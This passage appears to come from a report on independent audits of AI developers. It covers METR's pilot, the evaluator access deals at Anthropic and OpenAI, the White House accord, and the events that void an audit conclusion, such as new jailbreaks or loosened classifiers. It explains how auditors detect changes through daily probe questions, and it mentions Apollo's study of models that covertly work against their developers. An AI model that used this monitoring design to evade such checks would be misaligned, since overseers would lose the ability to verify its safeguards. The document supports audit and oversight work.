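METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". Some interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without a note. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It attributes some of these choices to needing good working relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure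 standards in future.

Letting companies leave silently seems the most harmful of these terms. If a fifth company had joined, seen worrying findings and left, the public report could look exactly the same, with results only from the companies willing to stay. METR could fix this by publishing the list of participants at the start, though fewer companies might then agree to take part. Getting four companies to join a first pilot may have justified the term, but a regulator that relied on repeated assessments should not accept it.

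### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio in the lowest. Four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI in November, and thezvi quotes many of the terms.

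| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
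| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week study of the company's tests of model behaviour | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. To reach AAL-3, METR would need the authority to examine anything, including the material now off limits. SecureBio's work is the closest in subject to Model M's biology claim, but SecureBio has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding that right once the current review ends.

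In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, and critics think the November terms break that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each organisation and in many cases approves who is on the research teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's first assessment, of a single training run, is narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This omission is serious because verifying a company's claims is half of what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit.

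Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under this voluntary agreement, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether each company's safety controls work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord doesn't name any auditors, so each company can choose its own.

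In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. An auditor hired at the deadline would have one month before that review. This might be enough for a short AAL-1 audit but not for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. OpenAI wrote in its November announcement, quoted by ITPro, that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so some companies may count work already begun.

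### What ends the conclusion's validity

Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, need a thorough review once or twice a year. A new release or an incident should trigger its own review, and software should monitor the product's behaviour continuously. The annex lists five events for Model M.

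| Event | Why it ends the conclusion | How the auditor finds out |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The novices tested a different model | Notice from the developer; a statistical comparison of the product's replies with those recorded during the test |
| Changed classifier | Requests that the system used to block may get through | Notice from the developer; fixed questions sent every morning |
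| New access tier | Novices may be able to reach a version with weaker safeguards | Notice from the developer; weekly checks of the price list and terms of use |
| Published bypass | The novices in the test could not have used it | A watch on public forums; trials of new methods on the stand-in task |
| Incident | Somebody may have got real help with the dangerous task | The developer's incident reports, the press and a confidential channel for employees |

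The audit's conclusion stops holding when a new jailbreak is published, even if the developer has changed nothing. The claim covers novices who can use any published jailbreak, so each new one makes them stronger than the attackers in the test. A new access tier matters only if those novices could use it. If the developer sells a less guarded version to vetted laboratories, the conclusion about the public application can still hold, but it doesn't extend to the new product.

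Automated checks produce false alarms. Suppose Model M normally has a 75% chance of answering each of the 20 morning questions, so it answers 15 on average. If the auditor raised an alarm whenever the model answered ten or fewer, chance alone would cause two or three alarms in six months. Requiring two such mornings in a row would cut the chance of any false alarm over the same period to under 4%. If a stricter classifier lowered the average to six, the two-morning rule would catch the change within two days about 97% of the time.

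The more dangerous change is a looser classifier, and this set of questions would detect it poorly because Model M already answers most of them. The auditor should add some harmless questions that Model M normally refuses. Anthropic loosened a classifier in August, when it retrained the Fable 5 biology classifier and the new version let more questions through. Even a good set of questions can miss a change that affects only files or long conversations, so the contract should also require the developer to report changes.

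Not every change requires a new audit. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and point out that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to require one. When one of the five events occurs, Model M's auditor suspends the conclusion and repeats the part of the test that the event affects. If a new jailbreak appears on a forum, for example, five new novices try it on the stand-in task. The auditor posts the current status on a public page and prints that page's address on every copy of the report, because customers may still share old copies long after the conclusion has lapsed.
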